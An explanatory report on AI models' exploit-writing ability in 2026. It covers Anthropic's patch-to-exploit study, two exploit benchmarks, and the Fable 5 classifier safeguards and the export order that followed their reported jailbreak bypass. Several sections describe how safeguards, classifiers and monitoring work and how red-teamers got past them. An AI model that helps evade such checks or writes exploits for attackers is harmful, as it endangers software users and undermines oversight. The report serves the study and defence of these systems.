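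These cases do not show that detection has become slower overall, because Anthropic chose them for being notable, and attackers it caught within a day would have had little chance to become notable. But they give no sign that detection has caught up with the pace of the attacks. In one ShinyHunters breach, the intruders went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

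## Anthropic's 2026 test of how fast models turn patches into exploits

Anthropic measured how quickly Claude models can turn a newly published fix into a working exploit, and Xiao and colleagues published the results on June 8, 2026. They gave the models 18 security patches for the Firefox browser and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, exploited eight of the flaws in each set.

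For comparison, the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in widely used network equipment, appeared about two weeks after the fix. The security company Mandiant analyzed 25 N-days in 2020 and found that 16 took a month or more to exploit.

### Firefox

All 18 patches fixed SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript in web pages, and shipped in Firefox 148 and 149 in February and March 2026. The agent had no internet access, so it could not look up a finished exploit, as Rohlf suspected GPT-4 of doing in 2024. For each patch, it received the changed lines of code, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of SpiderMonkey from before and after the fix.

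The researchers withheld Mozilla's advisory and the private bug report. They also removed the regression test, a short program that maintainers add to check that a flaw is gone. Such a test can be close to a proof of concept, so in this respect the agent had a harder task than an attacker reading the public code.

Six models had three attempts at each patch to write a proof of concept that crashed only the unpatched version. Opus 4.5 produced two, Opus 4.8 produced 11 and Mythos Preview produced 14. Mythos Preview needed about 12 minutes for its first and 40 minutes for the first 13, while the last took roughly three hours. When the researchers ran 50 attempts per patch, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws every time, while Opus 4.8 triggered only one every time.

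Each model then had three attempts to turn each of its proofs of concept into an exploit. The grader put a random secret in a file that JavaScript code should not be able to reach, and the exploit had to read the secret on the old version and fail to read it on the repaired one. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour and had eight after roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other two models built none. Anthropic's best public model was therefore nearly as good as Mythos Preview at triggering flaws but far worse at exploiting them.

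These times assume an attacker who works on all the patches at once. The researchers took the fastest attempts for each flaw and then ranked the flaws by time, so 12 hours is the time for the slowest of the eight exploits. One agent working through the patches one by one would need much longer, but an attacker can run many agents in parallel at the same cost per attempt.

### Windows

Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, so the agent had to work from compiled programs. It received the old and new versions of each file, a reconstruction of the old code by a standard reverse-engineering tool, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's public advisory. The reported times exclude the roughly two hours it took to prepare this material for all the files.

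The 21 flaws dated from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. All were local elevation-of-privilege flaws, which let someone who can already run programs as an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The researchers chose this type because a grader can check mechanically whether the account has gained full control.

Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes, and all 18 took under six hours and cost about $2,200 in total. Opus 4.8 crashed it through 15 flaws, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 through 13 each. Mythos Preview then built complete exploits for eight flaws for about $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. No other model built a complete exploit. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 made most of the necessary pieces but failed to join them. A second agent reran each exploit on a fresh machine and read the record of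 the attempt to rule out cheating.

Mythos Preview exploited 38 percent of the Windows flaws and 44 percent of the Firefox flaws. The two sets differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but closed source code does not seem to have protected Windows much against the strongest model.

### Hours against days

At the median wait of 19 days for a Firefox release, an attacker who needed 12 hours to build the exploits would have had more than 18 days to use them before users could install a repaired version.

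The researchers made this comparison retrospectively, using only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. They had also already separated the security patches from other changes to Firefox's code. An attacker watching the code on the first day would have to do that sorting too, which would add some time, but much less than 18 days.

Mozilla has since switched from monthly to roughly weekly small releases. A fix that goes into the next weekly release waits three and a half days on average, still seven times as long as Mythos Preview needed for all eight exploits.

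Windows users are better protected because Microsoft publishes the repaired files and the update together. An administrator who installs the update immediately can do so before an attacker has built an exploit. Few organisations update that quickly, and even Windows Autopatch takes seven days to reach 90 percent of devices. Xiao and colleagues write that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of these devices received the update. The Autopatch figures do not support "any", since some devices must get the patch well before day seven, but most would still have been exposed.

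Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026), published a month after the study, advises customers to install security updates as soon as possible and recommends hotpatching, which applies a fix without a restart and so removes one reason for delay. Microsoft also shares information with antivirus companies so they can prepare protection for machines that are not yet patched.

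Other software makers are publishing fixes more often. According to Ivanti, which sells patching software, Adobe moved from monthly to twice-monthly security bulletins in July 2026, and Cisco also adopted a twice-monthly schedule. This shortens the time a finished fix waits for publication, but it doesn't speed up installation, which is the slow part for Windows, and it gives administrators more dates to meet.

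### Microsoft's exploitability ratings

Microsoft's Exploitability Index rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, which is meant to help administrators who cannot install every patch at once decide which to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws in the study "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14, but for only five of the seven with higher ratings. The ratings therefore did not predict which flaws the model could trigger.

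In KBI.Media's *Tenable Patch Tuesday Commentary* (2026), the security company Tenable cites the 13 of 14 figure as evidence of how fragile the index has become. This is weaker evidence than Tenable suggests, because the index is about exploits and a crash is not an exploit. The eight complete exploits are better evidence. Xiao and colleagues mention one that used a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely", but Mythos Preview triggered only five of the higher-rated flaws, so at least three of the eight exploits must have used low-rated ones, unless it exploited a higher-rated flaw that it had earlier failed to trigger.

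The index has also been wrong about real attacks. Tenable points to a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that Microsoft originally rated less likely to be exploited. On July 1, 2026, the US government added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have used.

Microsoft (2026) had told customers in May to combine the index with the flaw's severity, whether exploit code is public, and whether anyone has observed an attack. The last two signals appear only after someone has published or used an exploit, which is late if writing one takes only hours. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft calibrates its ratings to human researchers. Ratings based on the scarcity of human skill will be too low once attackers can buy the same work for $2,000.

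### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Two academic benchmarks from May 2026 tested the same skill on other software. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave each model the patch and a short description for each of 41 published flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It measured how far each model got through 16 steps. The first steps are running the faulty code and causing a crash. The middle steps are reading and writing memory, first inside V8's sandbox, which confines the damage from a flaw, and then outside it. The last step is running the attacker's own code. A program checks most steps with fresh random values, so an answer copied from a published exploit fails.

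All nine models reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws, and most could cause crashes on many of them. The eight publicly available models then got stuck, nearly always before escaping the sandbox. None of the eight ran its own code in the main test, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws. The total rose to 21 with a second round in which the test program prompted the model to keep going or wrap up (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*).

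Mythos Preview's 123 attempts cost an average of $204 each, or about $25,000 in total. Including the failed attempts, that comes to about $1,400 for each flaw it exploited, which is of the same order as the Windows result. By comparison, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, read the transcripts and compared the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. In one case, the model carried out a plan that Lee and a colleague had dismissed as too complex.

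*ExploitGym* covers 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Its tasks start further along, because the model is given an input that already triggers the flaw and only has to build the exploit. By default, the model does not see the patch. In the main test, each model had one attempt of up to two hours, with standard defences switched off. GPT-5.4 built 54 exploits, placing third behind Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. None of the remaining models built more than 15.

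| Test | What the model received | Mythos Preview | Next best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Patch and before-and-after programs | 8 of 18 | Opus 4.8: 2 |
| Windows | Compiled files, list of changes, advisory | 8 of 21 | None |
| ExploitBench (main test) | Patch, description, source code | 18 of 41 | None |
| ExploitGym | Triggering input, description, source code | 157 of 898 | GPT-5.5: 120 |

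The success rate on ExploitGym is low partly because some of its flaws probably cannot be exploited. Its creators told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that they think only 60 to 70 percent can be. By that estimate, reported in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview exploited about 27 percent of the exploitable flaws. In 69 more cases, it reached the secret through a different flaw from the one it had been given, often a more powerful one nearby. An attacker who studies one patch may therefore find a vulnerability that the patch does not fix.

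Standard defences greatly reduced the models' success. When the researchers repeated the successful cases with protections such as randomised memory addresses switched on, Mythos Preview succeeded in 45 of its 157 cases and GPT-5.5 in 21 of its 120. Every model below GPT-5.4 failed in all of its cases. These results support Xiao and colleagues' argument that hardening software against whole classes of exploit, or rewriting critical parts in languages that prevent memory errors, would be more durable than racing to patch each flaw.

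On both benchmarks, many models could trigger a known flaw but very few could exploit it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, plausibly three to 13.

Mythos Preview's lead was short-lived. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September 2026 the company's new model of that name had a perfect score on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had averaged fewer than ten of the 16 steps. On ExploitGym, the new model succeeded on 42.4 percent of the flaws, though without the time limit.

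OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then built a new test because it worried that the model had seen ExploitBench's older flaws in training. The new test has 20 severe V8 flaws from June to August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had a 39 percent success rate. Remembered exploits may explain some of the fall from 100 percent, but the new test also includes official Chrome releases and possibly some flaws that can't be exploited, which could also have lowered the score. Even so, Astra's success rate on flaws at most a few months old is close to Mythos Preview's on Firefox and Windows, and OpenAI has no incentive to make Anthropic's results look good.

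That agreement matters because Anthropic tested its own models in the N-day study and had a commercial reason to report impressive results. The benchmarks are only partly independent of Anthropic. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, and the benchmark's creators then checked the records. Two of the researchers behind the N-day study, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also helped write *ExploitGym*. In that benchmark, Mythos Preview received extra instructions that other models did not. Only a Claude model judged whether Mythos Preview's exploits there had used the intended flaw, and in a check against human experts that judge had wrongly accepted two of 58. These problems could shift a few results but are far too small to explain the difference between 157 exploits and 15.

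### From an exploit to an attack

Neither the Firefox exploits nor the Windows exploits would be enough to take over a stranger's computer remotely. The Firefox exploits worked against SpiderMonkey, the browser's JavaScript engine, running on its own. In the full browser, an attacker who takes over the engine controls roughly one tab and still has to break out of the sandbox around it. The Windows exploits require the attacker to already have access to the machine.

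An exploit must also work outside the laboratory. Lee and Brumley did not test whether theirs would work on a slightly different version of Chrome or evade security software. An attacker would also have to find targets and deliver the exploit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gives some idea of what models still cannot do. Given real software and hardware and a concrete goal, GPT-6 Astra completed 39 percent of the challenges graded hard and none in the top grade, "Elite".

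These are real obstacles, but attackers already had to overcome them before AI. AI has made it much easier to write the exploit, which was the step that depended most on scarce experts.

### Why the safeguards were off

Xiao and colleagues switched off Anthropic's safeguards, including those on models it sells to the public. With the safeguards on, a failed attempt could have meant that the model lacked the skill or that a classifier had stopped it. The study therefore measures the models' ability to write exploits without safeguards. It doesn't test how well the safeguards block such requests, and a member of the public who sent Opus 4.8 the same patches might not have got an exploit.

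*ExploitGym* removed the safeguards for the same reason, through programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for approved security researchers. These lift the filters around a model but leave its refusal training in place. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 times and the open-weight GLM-5.1 refused 23 times, small numbers in a set of 898. (Epoch AI later gave GLM-5.1's successor, GLM-5.3, a Firefox test of its own.)

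The researchers then repeated the test on GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's ordinary filters switched back on. The filters blocked every attempt, 88.2 percent of them before the agent had taken any action. In the rest, the agent looked around briefly and made no progress towards an exploit. This is a good result for deployment controls, but the test was easy because the researchers openly asked for an exploit, whereas the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign had disguised their requests.

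Exploit writing also leaves a provider much less time to catch it than the two weeks Anthropic took to detect that campaign. Someone developing an exploit works on a private copy of the software, without touching a victim's system, and may be finished in an hour. If Anthropic banned the account the next morning, the attacker would still have the exploit. A classifier therefore has to stop the work in progress, even though a maintainer checking a fix would send much the same material.

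## Claude Mythos and Fable: a model withheld, then released with safeguards

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model, and said it had no plans to release it to the public. In June, it released a model of about the same ability with classifiers meant to keep attackers from using it for hacking. Three days later, Anthropic took that model offline for all customers because of a US government order.

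### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its reasons for withholding Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written many exploits without human guidance. Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, and some of them might not restrict access. It wanted defenders to have the model first, and it did not yet have safeguards it trusted to block the most dangerous uses.

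Some of the flaws had survived for decades. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement. For many flaws that still had no patch, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known without revealing the details before then.

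Anthropic started Project Glasswing with 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, offered up to $100 million in free use, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first model card it had published for a model it was not selling.

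The choice of partners made sense because one fix from Microsoft or the Linux developers can protect millions of machines. But it left Anthropic to decide which defenders got the best tool. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access. On June 2, Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

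### Ten thousand vulnerabilities and few patches

By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

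Anthropic gave fuller figures for a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 91 percent were real but agreed that only 62 percent were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of that severity to maintainers, who had patched 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, relays the company's totals for all severities, which were 1,596 flaws reported in 281 projects and 97 known patches.

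Anthropic explained that many of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes released without an advisory. It also conceded that it was adding to the workload of people who were already overworked. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. They used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

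The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He may be largely right about this, since Anthropic itself says public models can find large numbers of them. The model's clearest lead was in exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill Anthropic had most reason to keep from attackers.

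Anthropic's later figures deserve some suspicion too. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and exploits, examined Anthropic's public records after five months. Anthropic claimed that maintainers had fixed 421 of its findings, but its main list contained 82 CVE identifiers and its separate list of CVEs had 70. Some fixes never get an identifier, so 421 could still be correct, but the two lists are poor evidence for it because they contradict each other.

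Glasswing adds to the flaws that attackers can exploit during the patch gap. When a maintainer publishes a fix for a flaw that Mythos Preview found, a zero-day that perhaps nobody else knew about becomes an N-day that anyone can study. Attackers gain thousands of new leads this way, and users are safer only once they have installed the fixes. Withholding the model also kept attackers from using it to turn the fixes into exploits as they were published, the way Anthropic did in its own test.

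### One model in two forms

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Eighteen days later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its new safeguards as robust enough. The company had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, so the change was less sudden than it looks. Outsiders still had little time to test the safeguards.

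Claude Mythos 5 came out on the same day and is the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. At first, Anthropic offered it only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. This is the two-tiered arrangement that Daniel Kang suggested in 2024, with Anthropic deciding who belongs in the upper tier. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as exploit development but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

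### How the safeguards act on an agent's session

Anthropic trained Fable 5, like earlier models, to decline dangerous requests. The main addition is a set of classifiers that check the user's requests and the model's output during a session. If a classifier flags a cybersecurity request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice.

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to repair a known flaw and then write an exploit to prove the repair works. Fable 5 will normally do the repair. The exploit request should trigger a classifier and go to Opus 4.8, which has its own cyber safeguards and may refuse. Even if it complies, Opus 4.8 is far worse at writing exploits, as Anthropic's patch test showed. The fallback therefore limits the exploit-writing ability available to attackers, while an honest user who triggers it by accident can usually keep working.

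The classifiers screen for exploits, reconnaissance (scouting a target), and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others on the same network). This broad coverage addresses the weakness that attackers used in the 2025 espionage campaign, when they split intrusions into steps that looked harmless individually.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, a zone Anthropic calls the safety margin. A bypass that gets slightly past the classifiers should therefore reach only harmless work. As a result, programmers and security staff lose Fable 5's help with legitimate tasks.

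Ordinary programming is still allowed. By October, Anthropic also said anyone could use its public models to review code, patch known flaws, sort security alerts and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. The limit to one's own code will often be hard for a classifier to enforce, because anyone can download an open-source project and claim it as theirs.

Anthropic also began storing all traffic on these models for 30 days. A classifier that checks one session at a time can miss an attack spread over many, but investigators can look for the pattern later in the stored traffic. Many business customers dislike having their data stored, and Anthropic admitted that the rule had real drawbacks.

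### What the tests covered

When Anthropic ran its cyber evaluations with the classifiers set to block requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 made no progress. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these runs, so they show only that the classifiers detect undisguised hacking requests. When the classifiers passed requests to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 performed about as well as that model.

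Other tests did involve attempts to evade the safeguards. An outside partner sent harmful requests as single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. In a public bounty programme, testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker against Fable 5 for up to 400 turns. The attacker started again or went back a few steps whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public models, though most of the tasks were simple.

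AISI's progress deserves the most weight because its testers had little time and a determined attacker would have more. The single-message tests are the least informative about agents, since a real operator uses many messages. Anthropic wanted jailbreaks to take enough time and resources that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale, but it did not claim that its safeguards were unbreakable.

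### What happens when attackers are rare

Nearly everyone who asks a model for help with security has a legitimate reason, so false alarms are a serious problem even for an accurate classifier. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million security sessions are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99 percent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will stop 990 malicious sessions and miss ten. It will also interrupt 99,990 legitimate sessions, so only about one in 102 flagged sessions will be malicious.

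More generally, let *q* be the share of sessions that are malicious, *t* the share of malicious sessions that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of legitimate sessions that it flags. The share of flagged sessions that are malicious is then:

*tq* / (*tq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

When *q* is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on *f*. In the example, catching every attacker instead of 99 percent would hardly change that share, while cutting false alarms from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would raise it to about half.

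These numbers are invented for illustration. Anthropic reports that the fallback occurs in fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions. That figure includes correct flags, as well as flags for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, so it is not a false-alarm rate.

False positives on this scale help explain why Anthropic sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead of banning the user. At five minutes each, human reviewers would need about 8,400 hours to check all the flags in the example. If trusted access moved 90 percent of the legitimate sessions to verified accounts with looser safeguards, the classifier would interrupt about 10,000 honest users instead of 100,000 and still stop the same attackers.

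The ten missed sessions matter despite their small number, because an attacker needs only one working exploit and can copy it. Attackers can also try again, but a long run of blocked attempts looks suspicious and gives Anthropic a reason to ban the account before an attempt succeeds.

### The order of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, as well as those abroad. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The software developer Simon Willison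 (2026) lost access at 9:59 p.m., according to a script he ran to record the time.

Access came back in stages:

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Organisations with access to Mythos Preview |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | US organisations approved by the government |
| July 1 | The public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks on readmitting other partners |

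In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Defenders, including the US companies the order was presumably meant to protect, had meanwhile lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. Anthropic kept its other models running, so Glasswing members should still have had Mythos Preview.

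### Whether using a model is an export

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions of export law that Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under a separate regulation, the department can send a company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, notifying it that it needs a licence because a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department had regularly sent such letters to companies that export chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

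Two features of the order were legally doubtful. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered nearly all foreigners, Canadians as well as Russians. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had for years advised companies that using software on a remote server is not one. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access.

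Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the second problem in detail. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the supplier releases the technology itself. Fable 5 users receive answers to their prompts but don't see the weights or source code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, a practice called distillation. That argument looks weak because the same regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct some of its source code.

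In a June 18 letter, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

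### What the reported bypass amounted to

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was one of Glasswing's founding partners. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Commerce acted because another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration. White House adviser David Sacks presented the block as temporary. He hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable 5 back on general release, according to InfoQ (2026).

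Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the day of the order, described the flaws as minor and previously known. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Its later tests support its main point. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

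These comparisons show that the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they could not have got elsewhere, but not how much more the same technique could have produced against harder targets. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the model's special abilities, but the public has only its word for this. The company's first statement did not mention the exploit code, which it disclosed on June 30. The government offered no public evidence that the bypass had unlocked anything dangerous. Based on what is known, the classifiers did fail, but the consequences were small and a worldwide recall was out of proportion to them.

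Part of the dispute was about what the safeguards were for. A single bypass proved that they had failed if they were meant to make misuse impossible, but Anthropic had promised only to make misuse difficult and to catch it early. For more than two weeks, the order stopped attackers from using Fable 5, but it could not affect models they already had on their own machines, and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out during the shutdown.

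### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. The classifier also interrupts legitimate users' routine programming and debugging more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong, which makes the department's original order harder to justify.

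Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would rate each one by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. Such a scale might have prevented the dispute if both sides had accepted it beforehand.

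Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. In his letter of June 30, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. Customers' access to the models therefore depends on an official's judgment as well as Anthropic's.

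### Who can use the models in December 2026

Anthropic kept the two-part arrangement. In August it gave more defenders access to Mythos 5's abilities through security companies and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). It launched an updated public model, Fable 5.1, in September, followed by the current Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that these two are again a single model with different safeguards.

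Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable 5.2. For most users, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic now sells the much newer Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5's skill at finding vulnerabilities may be the reason. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 81.3 percent on a test called CVE Rediscovery, slightly more than Mythos 5.1, a model Anthropic reserves for verified users. Anthropic's ordinary models have thus caught up with the ones it once restricted, so the difference between what the public and a verified specialist can do now depends largely on classifiers.

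Security professionals can apply for looser safeguards and for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has had three tiers since October 6:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
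| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier without reapplying for the current models. Anthropic and the US government jointly review everyone else's applications to that tier. Anthropic also considers whether a foreign state could compel an applicant to share its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, according to an earlier version of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and some other uses in every tier.

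Madhavapeddy, whom Claude Fable refused to help in August, could now apply for Defense Access as an open-source maintainer. He would need a government identity document and possibly a live photograph. Defense Access would let him confirm that a flaw in his library is real, but exploit development requires Red Team Access, which individuals cannot get.

Approved organisations must replace their API keys at least every seven days to limit the damage from stolen keys, but a thief could still have up to seven days to use one, which is plenty of time to misuse it. From December 15, even the lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys.

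Anthropic still keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default, but it now lets eligible business customers use the model without any storage until it finishes a system that runs the safety checks on the customers' own infrastructure. Until then, investigators cannot search those customers' past sessions for an attack. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports a broader difficulty with monitoring frontier models, which increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning.

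## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI began loosening its safeguards for verified security specialists on February 5, 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It did so through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which started together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work on its own for hours or even days. By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic had picked only a few dozen organisations.

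According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), restrictions that did not distinguish defenders from attackers had hindered legitimate work. OpenAI therefore kept the restrictions for the public and relaxed them for people who verify their identity.

### One request at three levels of access

OpenAI trains its public models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and runs classifiers alongside them. It warned from the start that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate developers.

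OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) used the React flaw of December 2025 to show how GPT‑5.5's response depends on the user's access. The user gave the model the CVE entry and React's announcement and asked for a working exploit. With standard safeguards, either the system flagged the chat and pointed the user to the Trusted Access programme, or GPT‑5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. For a verified user, GPT‑5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it against.

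The user then asked for a test of the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 refused, even for a verified user. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, prepared the attack and tested it on the practice server.

This is N-day exploitation from public information, the task that the Illinois researchers gave GPT-4 in 2024. The second request didn't show that the user had permission to attack the website. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied because OpenAI had already decided to trust the account.

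### How OpenAI checks and monitors its users

Under OpenAI's current rules, an individual applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. The applicant first secures the account with at least two sign-in methods, including a physical security key (a small device that proves the owner is present). Passwords then stop working for that account, as do codes sent by text message or email. The applicant next completes an identity check, and OpenAI decides whether to approve the application. Existing members had until October 1, 2026 to meet the same requirements.

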